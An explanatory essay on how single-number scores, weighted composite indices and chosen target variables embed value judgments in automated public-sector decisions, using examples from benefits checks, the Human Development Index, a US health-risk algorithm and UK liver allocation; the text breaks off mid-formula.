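# Single-score benchmarks and the choice of objectives in automated public decisions

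## From a public purpose to a single number

Public agencies use software to help decide which benefit claims to check, which homeless people to house first, which jobseekers to train and which visa applications to approve. Much of this software gives each person or case a score. Its builders also judge the software by a score, often accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Critics in computer science and the social sciences argue that no such figure can settle what a public system ought to do. They argue that a formula combining several goals must weigh them against one another, and that organisations trying to improve a number may neglect what it doesn't measure.

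An *objective function* is the formula whose value builders try to make as large or as small as possible when they build a system. That value is a *scalar*, meaning a single number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare finished systems. The scoring rule need not match the objective function, though it too usually produces a single number.

### The chain of choices

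A law might require a benefits agency to pay people their full entitlement, to pay promptly, and to guard public money against error and fraud. A computer program cannot apply these requirements directly. Before a claimant receives a decision letter, someone has to choose a task, a target, a formula, a threshold and an action, and one person rarely makes all five choices.

The legislature sets the purpose, and the agency's managers choose which part of it to automate. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, review research on American local government and describe how policy-makers select a manageable part of a larger problem. Officials may see fraud or excess cost where residents see poverty or poor transit. Even a narrow task leaves room for disagreement. An employment agency could try to raise average outcomes across all jobseekers, but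 *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) observes that such agencies often put the people in greatest need first. The managers of the imaginary benefits agency decide to look for claims with serious errors, which already leaves prompt payment out of the task.

Data scientists usually then choose the *target variable*, the recorded outcome that they train the system to predict. The agency has no direct record of serious errors, only the findings of past investigations, so the team trains the system to predict whether an investigator recorded a serious error. That record is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the agency wants to know. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Here it depends on whom the investigators chose to look at and how well they recognised errors. Passi and Barocas (2019) point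 out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that if the same faulty process labelled both the training data and the test data, the performance figures show how well the model predicts the label but cannot show when the model is wrong about the world.

Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated how to define the problem as they worked, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid but also simple, predictable, portable and cheap to produce, and they would swap one candidate for another if the first proved too hard to predict. Neither study covered a benefits office, so applying the findings to government is a guess, though a reasonable one.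 Levy and colleagues describe a public-sector tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services in the next year, so that the county can house them first. High cost may well go with high need, but unless the county has already decided that cost should set priority, the people who build the model make housing policy by picking the target. Using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions is called *predictive optimisation*.

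The data scientists, or the company that employs them, then choose a formula to measure how good the predictions are. This choice also determines how much each kind of mistake counts. The mistakes are *false positives*, people whom the system wrongly flags, and *false negatives*, cases that it should have flagged but missed.

Most such models produce a risk score rather than a decision, so someone must also set a *threshold*, the score above which the agency flags a person or treats them differently. People who know the work often help choose it. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of data scientists and clinicians deciding together what risk score should qualify a patient for a care programme. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025), on regional overdose prevention, suggests that health bodies may need to tie a risk score to defined policies, such as a threshold above which an area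 counts as "high risk". Staffing can also determine the threshold. If the benefits agency can investigate only 600 claims, it may set the threshold at the 600th-highest score.

The last choice is what happens to a person the model flags. The flag might prompt a phone call, a request for documents or a stop on payments, and the model's accuracy is the same in all three cases. In *Bureaucracy*, Raso and Adelmant describe a Canadian program that sorts tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens. It approves the "low-risk" ones automatically and sends only those it flags to an official. Flagged applicants may then receive a refusal they cannot understand.

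When an agency buys a system from a vendor, it becomes harder to tell who made which choices. Levy and colleagues report a warning from the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger about a "procurement mindset". American administrative law often requires agencies to keep records and involve the public when they make substantive policy, but it often exempts purchasing. An agency that treats a risk model as a purchase can therefore hand policy choices to a contractor without noticing. Contrary to that mindset, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) holds that adding a predictive model to an intake process typically changes the programme itself. Formalising a task can also help because, as Levy and colleagues note, an agency that must write down what it means by "risk" gives the public something definite to argue with, provided the public gets to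 see it.

### Algorithmic bureaucracy

*Algorithmic bureaucracy* is public administration in which software does some of the classifying and deciding that officials used to do. The conference paper *Algorithmic bureaucracy* introduced the term in 2019, in research on British local government. Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, using documents, a survey and interviews. They found that councils were at an early stage of adopting chatbots and predictive tools. They argue that several groups with different kinds of knowledge take part in the design, and that staff and software become entangled in the daily work. They therefore reject the simple story that power passes from the official at the counter to the designer of the system. They are fairly hopeful, and think the new arrangement can cope with complexity while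 keeping bureaucracy's older values, such as impartiality.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, place the same change in a longer history and are more worried about it. They start from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states made society "legible" by forcing it into standard categories such as surnames and straight streets. Machine learning continues to classify people, but with finer categories that keep changing. The main difference they see is in the feedback. People who know how an office has classified them can object, comply or cheat, and the office may revise its categories in response. People sorted by a model often don't know it has happened. Hierarchy persists but is harder to see, and part of it is in the objective function, which they describe as the "weighted goals" an algorithm maximises. Their main examples are commercial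 platforms, where the owner picks the weights to suit the business, whereas a public agency has to answer for its weights to people who never agreed to them.

Officials remain part of such a system. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that rigid rules shift discretion to whoever controls the remaining uncertainties. In a French state monopoly, the mechanics held this discretion because nobody else could repair the machines. By analogy, human judgment in an algorithmic system is concentrated where the program cannot turn a rule into an action on its own.

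### How one score became normal

The habit of stating a goal as one formula comes in good part from military planning. In 1946 the mathematician George Dantzig was advising the US Air Force, which wanted a faster way to compute schedules for deployment, training and supply. *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981) illustrates the difficulty with the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways, far too many to compare one by one. Planners instead followed ad hoc "ground rules" from their superiors, and Dantzig's model at first had no objective function.

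By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to make the objective explicit. In the notation of Cottle (2024), in *George B. Dantzig*, a linear programme takes the form

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \; cx \quad \text{such that} \quad Ax = b.$$

The list $x$ gives the amount of each activity, $A$ and $b$ describe what the available resources allow, and $c$ assigns a number to each activity. Multiplying each amount by its number and adding the results gives one total, and Dantzig's simplex method finds the plan with the lowest total. Cottle cautions that Dantzig introduced the objective function to military planning but did not invent it. Dantzig saw it as a cure for confusing means with ends. He wrote that if you ask a Navy man how to win the war, he will say to build battleships. The complaint is fair and supports stating objectives openly. But somebody still has to choose the numbers in $c$, because the simplex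 method takes them as given.

The approach soon spread to city government. In 1952 Dantzig joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began by doing research for the Air Force, and RAND later took its methods to American cities. Levy and colleagues describe its work on closing fire stations in New York. Deaths and property damage were relatively rare and depended on much besides the fire department, so the modellers used response time as their proxy. They gave lieutenants stopwatches to measure it, but some uncooperative firefighters fudged the times.

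Machine learning arrived at the single score differently. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had paid for years of grand promises about artificial intelligence and could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers all worked on one concrete problem with the same public data and the organisers scored their programs on data held back from training. A modern predictive benchmark has a similar structure, with a learning problem, a dataset in two parts, a metric and a public ranking. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines the metric as a way to summarise performance "as a single number or score". Funding reinforced the habit. A researcher quoted in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our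 Past* (2023), a history of language processing, recalled that DARPA's attitude under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, was "show me the metrics".

Single-score benchmarks spread in large part because they worked. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the standard criticisms but still credits competition on shared tests with driving the field forward. His explanation is that model rankings tend to hold across datasets. The better of two models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to be better on other image collections too, although the accuracy figures themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Rankings are enough for a researcher choosing between methods, but a benefits agency needs to know how often a system will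 be wrong about its own claimants, and it cannot learn that from an accuracy figure for another dataset.

### Ten thousand claims

The imaginary agency has 10,000 claims, of which 300 contain a serious error, and can choose between two systems. System A flags nobody, while System B flags 600 people and finds 200 of the 300 errors.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 0 | 600 |
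| Errors found | 0 | 200 |
| Errors missed (false negatives) | 300 | 100 |
| People wrongly flagged (false positives) | 0 | 400 |
| Claims classified correctly | 9,700 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |

On accuracy, the system that does nothing wins. *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020) calls accuracy a typical metric for this kind of task, so the example is not a trick with some exotic formula. The reason for the odd result is easy to see once the metric is written out. Freiesleben and Zezulka define a model's error on a test set as an average penalty. For $n$ claims,

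$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is what the agency knows about claim $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the system's answer, $y_i$ is the recorded truth and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. Accuracy sets the penalty at 1 for any mistake and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average from 1. System A makes 300 mistakes and System B makes 500.

Accuracy treats missing a serious error and flagging an innocent claimant as equally bad. If a missed error is instead $w$ times as bad as a false flag, System A's total penalty is $300w$ and System B's is $100w + 400$. The penalties are equal at $w = 2$, and above that System B has the lower penalty. This $w$ is an *exchange rate*, the amount of one goal that is traded for one more unit of another. It can't be calculated from the 10,000 records. It depends on how much money a typical error loses, whether a flag means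 a phone call or a month without income, and how much the agency thinks each of those matters. Even the weighted version leaves out the cost of 600 investigations and the delay to everyone else's claim.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on a single score runs as follows.

1. Public tasks have several goals, and the goals conflict. The benefits agency cannot catch every error, trouble no honest claimant and pay everyone at once.
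2. A single score fixes exchange rates between those goals. Accuracy does so by counting every mistake as 1. A *composite score*, which combines several measurements into one number, usually does so through the weights in an average.
3. Those rates are value judgments. Data can show how many people each system wrongly flags, but not how many false flags it is worth accepting to catch one more error.
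4. Reporting only the score hides them. A minister who hears "97% against 95%" has no way of knowing that the comparison turns on $w$.
5. Pursuing the score damages what it omits, a pattern that social scientists know as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

The conclusion is that a single score cannot by itself say what a public system should do.

The conclusion does not depend on all five premises. It follows if public goals conflict and any score trades them off at rates that somebody had to choose on grounds of value. It would hold even for an agency that published its weights and whose staff never distorted their work to suit the number. The premises about concealment and damage are claims about what happens in practice, and they make the conclusion urgent. To defeat the argument outright, a defender of single scores has to attack an earlier premise, for instance by showing that conflicting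 aims can be combined into one objective without loss. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has taken up that question, as have Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi in joint work.

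## How a composite score trades one goal against another

It takes only arithmetic to check the second premise, that a single score fixes exchange rates between goals. Suppose the benefits agency scores its local offices on two measurements. Speed, $q_1$, is the share of claims an office decides within the legal time limit, and correctness, $q_2$, is the share it decides without a mistake. The usual way to make one number out of them is a weighted average:

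$$S = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

### The ratio of the weights

If an office gains a little speed, $\Delta q_1$, and loses a little correctness, $\Delta q_2$, its score stays the same when $w_1 \Delta q_1 = w_2 \Delta q_2$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\Delta q_2}{\Delta q_1} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

The ratio of the weights, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, determines how much of one goal an office can give up for a gain in another without changing its score. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on correctness, an office can gain ten percentage points of speed, lose fifteen percentage points of correctness and keep the same score. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, argues that nobody can judge a composite index without knowing this ratio, because it determines whether the index goes up or down when one component improves at another's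 expense.

Say office X scores 0.95 on speed and 0.60 on correctness, while office Y scores 0.70 and 0.80. X is 0.25 ahead on speed and 0.20 behind on correctness, so X has the higher average when

$$0.25\,w_1 > 0.20\,(1 - w_1), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w_1 > \frac{0.20}{0.45} \approx 0.44.$$

With equal weights, X scores 0.775 and Y scores 0.750. If speed carries 40% of the weight, Y leads by 0.76 to 0.74. A manager who chooses equal weights because they look neutral is therefore also choosing X. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) reports that equal weighting is the most common scheme for composite indices. Its proponents admit that the components almost certainly differ in importance, but defend equal weights as the choice likely to cause the least disagreement.

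### Compensation

In a weighted average, strength in one respect can make up for failure in another. Olaf Frommann (2026) calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory" for this reason in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*. This is often what people want, since most of us would accept a slightly slower office that made far fewer mistakes. But a weighted average is a poor choice when good results on other measures should never make up for failure on one of them.

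Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average of two or more measurements, whatever their positive weights, can rank a system that fails completely on the critical measurement above one that does not. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 matters much more than misreading a letter in a paragraph of text. If the critical measurement has weight $w$, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else has an average of $1 - w$. A second system that scores the same number $b$ on everything has an average of $b$. Because $w$ is less than 1, $b$ can be above 0 and still below $1 - w$, in which case the first system has the higher average.

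If the critical measurement carries 20% of the weight, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else has a composite score of 0.8 and beats a system that scores 0.7 on every measurement. If the weight rises to 90%, the lopsided system scores 0.1 and can still beat an even system, but only one that scores below 0.1 throughout. The proof shows that such pairs are possible, though an agency may never encounter one. Lonkar concludes from it that a composite score may rank systems that already meet the critical requirement, but should not decide whether they meet it.

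### Stretching a scale

The exchange rate depends on the scale of each measurement as well as on the weights, so publishing the weights does not fully disclose it. Suppose no office has ever scored below 0.5 on correctness, and the agency decides to use the whole scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. Office X's correctness drops from 0.60 to 0.20 and office Y's from 0.80 to 0.60. With equal weights, Y now wins by 0.65 to 0.575. The winner has changed even though neither office's performance has, and the agency can still truthfully say that it weights speed and correctness equally.

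Wolfert (2026) gives the general rule in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*. If someone replaces a score $s$ with $s' = as + b$, they keep the same trade-off only if they also replace its weight $w$ with $w/a$. Stretching the correctness scale made $a = 2$, so each original point of correctness counted double. The agency would have had to halve the weight on correctness, relative to speed, to keep the ranking unchanged.

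Wolfert, who works at Delft University of Technology, criticises the wider practice of *cost-function scalarisation*, which means converting several kinds of performance into scores, penalties or sums of money and adding them up into one quantity to minimise. A price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide depends on whose losses the valuers counted and how far ahead they looked, so it does not follow from the physics of emissions. Using points instead of euros leaves the same problem, since scoring both safety and cost from 0 to 1 doesn't make a tenth of a safety point worth a tenth of a cost point. A €1 million gain to one party and a €1 million loss to another sum to zero whether or not the loser accepts the outcome.

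Wolfert's remedy is to model what each affected party prefers, put those preferences on a common scale, exclude any option that a party finds unacceptable, and then combine the preferences. This makes it clearer where the numbers come from. But the last step is still a weighted sum, now with a weight for each party as well as each goal, so somebody still has to decide how much each party counts. The calculation can't be used to determine whether a right set of weights exists.

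### Options that no weights can select

An agency can rule out some options without an exchange rate. It can discard an option when another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*. X and Y are both on it, because each is better than the other on at least one goal.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that the option with the best weighted average always lies on the frontier if the weights are positive. The converse, that every option on the frontier wins under some set of weights, requires the frontier to be convex, which roughly means that it has no dents. Where there is a dent, some options on the frontier never win, whatever the weights.

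Three stylised office designs are enough to show it. One is always on time and never correct, (1, 0). Another is always correct and never on time, (0, 1). A balanced design scores (0.45, 0.45). None of them beats another on both goals, so all three are on the frontier. Their weighted averages are

$$w_1, \qquad 1 - w_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45.$$

The weights $w_1$ and $1 - w_1$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and the balanced design loses whatever the weights are. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such an option "unsupported", which is the standard term. If the balanced design had scored 0.55 on both goals, it would have won for any speed weight between 0.45 and 0.55.

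Frommann tested the same effect on two smooth curves, each showing the possible compromises between two penalties that run from 0 to 1. At an even compromise, both penalties were about 0.37 on the first curve and about 0.56 on the second. Frommann tried 99 weightings, from 1% to 99%, and on the second curve the weighted sum selected only the two ends. A manager who experimented with the weights there would see the recommendation jump from one extreme to the other, and might well conclude that no middle option existed.

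A reasonable objection is that the agency could average 0.5 on both goals, rather than 0.45, by running the always-on-time design in half its offices and the always-correct design in the rest. That is right if only the totals matter, but claimants might disagree, because half of them would get prompt but wrong decisions and the other half would get correct but late ones.

### Other ways to combine the scores

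Other rules can select the balanced design, and some of them also reverse the order of offices X and Y.

| Rule | Office X | Office Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.775 | 0.750 | X |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.755 | 0.748 | X |
| Worst-case score | 0.60 | 0.70 | Y |
| Minimum correctness of 0.75 | fails | passes | Y |

The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead of adding them. For two scores with equal weights it is $\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$, and its exchange rate is $q_2/q_1$, which changes from office to office. At X, which is already fast, a point of speed is worth 0.63 points of correctness. At Y it is worth 1.14. Using the geometric mean implies a value judgment that equal percentage improvements are equally good, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. A zero on any one score makes the whole score zero, which is why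 the balanced design beats both extremes. Where the designers put the zero therefore matters, and Frommann attributes part of the method's avoidance of extremes to this choice.

The *worst-case score* keeps only the lowest measurement. Diaz (2024) discusses it in *Pessimistic Evaluation* for search engines and recommender systems, where the scores belong to different users rather than different goals. Diaz identifies the average with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's benefit, and the worst case with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which puts the worst-off first. If one system gives three users benefits of 1, 0 and 0 and another gives each of them 0.3, the average favours the first system, even though two of its three users get no benefit.

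The worst-case rule ignores improvements anywhere but the worst case, so it cannot separate benefits of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 from benefits of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Diaz reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 search competition tied on their worst case, and therefore recommends breaking ties by the next-worst score, and so on upwards. When the rule is applied to goals rather than users, the agency must also decide that their scales are comparable before it can call 0.60 on correctness X's worst score and rank it below Y's 0.70 on speed. A weighted version of the rule compares each measurement's distance from an ideal value, and *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that it can reach the whole frontier, including any dents. Using this version, however, requires the agency to choose weights again.

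A *minimum requirement* sets a level that an office or system must reach before its average is considered, however strong it is elsewhere. Choosing that level is a value judgment, and the cutoff can be harsh, since an office at 0.749 fails while one at 0.751 passes. Lonkar proposes a minimum requirement for each critical kind of error. A system that passes can still rank first despite being somewhat worse than another on the critical measurement, as can also happen with the geometric mean or the worst-case score. But the requirements do ensure that the winner is good enough, provided the agency has tested enough cases. To be 95% confident that critical errors occur in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester would need about 2,995 independent cases with no critical errors.

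### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, ranks countries by combining life expectancy, education and income per person with equal weights. In 2010 the programme replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, so that the lower a country scored on one component, the more of another it would need to offset a further loss. Under the arithmetic mean, that amount had been fixed.

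To combine the components, the index's designers rescale each one between a lower and an upper bound, and they use the logarithm of income. For a country with income per person $y$ and life expectancy $L$, holding the index constant gives the implied value of one more year of life:

$$V = y \cdot \frac{\ln y - \ln y_{\min}}{L - L_{\min}}.$$

This value shrinks towards zero as income approaches the lower bound $y_{\min}$, and Zimbabwe's income was only just above it. Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) put the value of an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of average income there. The next lowest value was $5.51, in Liberia, and in the richest countries the figure was about $9,000. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. A policy that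 raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and cut average life expectancy by a year would have raised its HDI. According to Ravallion, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the country ranked one place above it.

Francisco Rodríguez, who led research for the index, answered the criticism in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). He defended the multiplication with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic, where health should become a higher priority than before. The old formula could not reflect that change. He also rejected the idea that the figures put a value on life. He argued that the index measures *capabilities*, the conditions people have for building a life they find meaningful. Extra income expands capabilities a great deal in a poor country but very little in a rich one, so matching a year of life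 in a rich country takes an enormous amount of income.

Ravallion's rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), pointed out that the index's designers had changed the formula because they disliked its old trade-offs, so they could hardly call trade-offs irrelevant. It added that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries, which the diminishing usefulness of income does not explain. The rejoinder seems right to the extent that any index of this kind has exchange rates, whatever its designers intend it to measure. Rodríguez is also right that nobody thinks a year of a Zimbabwean's life is worth 51 cents. That is a problem with the index, because its designers, Ravallion suspects, never adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

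A better formula is hard to find. Ravallion proposed an alternative, but *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that indices of the same family had more sensible trade-offs than the official index but produced less sensible rankings. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, still defends a formula in which each component matters more when the others are high, because he considers balanced development important in its own right.

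### When the weights make no difference

One could object that the choice of weights matters little in practice, because good offices tend to be good at everything, so any reasonable weights will give much the same ranking. As evidence for this, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds considerable agreement between the country rankings produced by rival formulas for the index. The World Bank scores poor countries' policies and institutions, and it allocates loans using a version of the score that puts 68% of the weight on governance. Ravallion calculated a correlation of 0.96 between that version and the equally weighted one.

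Foster and colleagues worked out exactly when the objection holds. One option stays ahead of another under every possible set of weights only if it is at least as good on every measurement. If it is worse on even one, a critic can put all the weight there and reverse the order. With two measurements and no ties, the share of pairs whose order survives all weights is

$$p = \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Unrelated measurements ($\tau = 0$) leave half of the pairs safe, and even strong agreement of 0.8 leaves one pair in ten open to reversal.

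In the 2004 data for the Human Development Index, 69.8% of the 15,576 pairs of countries kept the same order whatever weights were given to health, education and income. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 pairs did. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006 and was ahead on every component, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland led Canada by the same margin, but taking five percentage points of weight from education and five from income and giving them to health put Canada ahead. In an index of economic freedom with ten components, 6.5% of all country pairs kept their order under all weights.

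Allowing every possible set of weights is a severe test, since hardly anyone wants to judge a country on income alone. Foster and colleagues also tried a milder test, in which each of the three components carried between a quarter and a half of the weight. With weights limited to that range, 91.8% of all pairs of countries kept their order, as did 46.7% of the pairs among the top ten.

 

So the objection holds for separating strong performers from weak ones, but it is much less helpful for choosing from a shortlist. If an agency has already removed every option that another one beats on every measure, the order of any two remaining options depends on the weights. High correlations can also hide large changes for individual cases. Two versions of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking had a correlation of 0.982, yet Ravallion notes that one country fell from about 50th place to 80th between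 them.

A correlation across offices is also weak evidence about the choices within any one of them. Speed and correctness may rise together across the country because well-staffed offices do better at both. But in any given month an office has a fixed staff, so each hour a caseworker spends checking a decision makes the next claimant wait an hour longer.

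## Choosing what the system predicts

Somebody has to choose the measurements before they can be weighted against each other. In predictive software, this means choosing the target variable, which often involves a bigger value judgment than any weight. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants software to find good employees and decides that good employees are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage, even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Even if the software predicted lateness perfectly, the company couldn't tell from its accuracy that lateness was the wrong thing to predict.

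### What accuracy leaves out

Write $Y$ for what the records show about a case, $Y^*$ for what the agency actually wants to know, and $\hat{Y}$ for the system's prediction. Accuracy estimates $P(\hat{Y} = Y)$, the chance that the prediction matches the record, and $Y^*$ does not appear in it. Suppose the system disagrees with the records in a share $e$ of cases, and the records disagree with the aim in a share $d$. The share of cases in which the system is wrong about the aim then lies somewhere between

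$$|e - d| \quad\text{and}\quad e + d.$$

A system that reproduces the records perfectly has $e = 0$ and scores 100%, but it is still wrong about the aim in a share $d$ of cases. The agency can calculate $e$ from its test data, but not $d$.

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that what a system predicts can differ from what decision-makers want to know, even when the records are flawless. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, but a simpler model trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The likely explanation was that doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, often sending them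 straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked.

The deaths were recorded correctly, but they reflected the care each patient had actually received, and the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. A hospital that relied on the predictions would have given asthmatic patients low priority for admission and so denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive.

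### Three faults

The benefits agency could choose a bad target by predicting a proxy that differs from its aim. For example, it might train the system on the size of each claim because payment figures are complete and easy to get. The system would then find expensive claims, many of which would be correct.

A system might rely on a biased record, such as the findings of investigators who have spent years looking harder at one district than at the others. Arrest records have the same weakness, since arrests depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that collecting more information about each person generally improves predictions of the recorded outcome but can worsen predictions of the true one. A home address, for instance, might help predict arrests only because police patrol some neighbourhoods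 more heavily.

The agency might also leave out an aim. It presumably cares whether stopping a payment will leave a family unable to buy food, but if no record measures that, the model leaves it out, however well it predicts errors. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this problem "omitted payoffs bias", and applies the term whenever people care about more than the risk that a model predicts. This fault is the hardest to repair because, while the agency can replace a proxy or clean up a record, someone still has to decide how much an omitted aim counts even after the agency has measured it.

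A careful agency may also find several targets it could defend. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. If two targets are both reasonable, a combination of them arguably is too. This freedom can be useful because, as Passi and Barocas note, an employer may be able to find a target that serves the business just as well as the original and disadvantages a protected group less.

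### Health costs and health needs

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used tool. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to the tool's inputs, objective function and predictions, and to data on what later happened to the patients.

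The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

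The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs, about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, demands from work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. When people get less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of their costs will underestimate how ill they are.

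The researchers simulated closing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from swapping patients, so a hospital can't use it to predict the effect of choosing another target. To estimate that effect, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

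| Target | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performs best on its own target. A hospital would therefore buy the first if it compared the three on total costs, or the third if it compared them on illness, and the evidence would support either choice. Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, a large effect but much smaller than the one in the swapping exercise.

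Leaving the final decision to doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

When the researchers told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data partly address the concern about a single centre.

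Later researchers have looked for ways to detect such a target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased of the three outcomes using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity. That is plausible if the test checks whether cost measures how much care people use. Obermeyer and colleagues more or less tested whether cost measures need, and found that it did not.

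A better target would have fixed most of the problem here, and objections to the tool were mainly objections to its target. Choosing a target still requires some judgment. The new one combines predicted illness and predicted cost into a single score, so its designers had to decide how much weight to give each. A count of chronic conditions may also miss people who rarely see a doctor, because nobody has diagnosed them. Hospitals run these programmes to help the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that those are the sickest patients.

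### Five years of a new liver

The UK has too few donor livers for everyone who needs one. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the health service considered when it designed a national allocation system. It could give each liver to the patient most likely to die without it (need), the one likely to live longest after the operation (utility), or the one who would gain the most extra life (benefit). The Trust says the goals cannot all be given equal weight, because the liver would go to a different person under each.

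The service chose benefit. Since 2018 it has ranked most adults on the list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which it recalculates for each liver from 28 facts about the donor and the patient. In simplified form,

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_T(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_W(t)\,dt,$$

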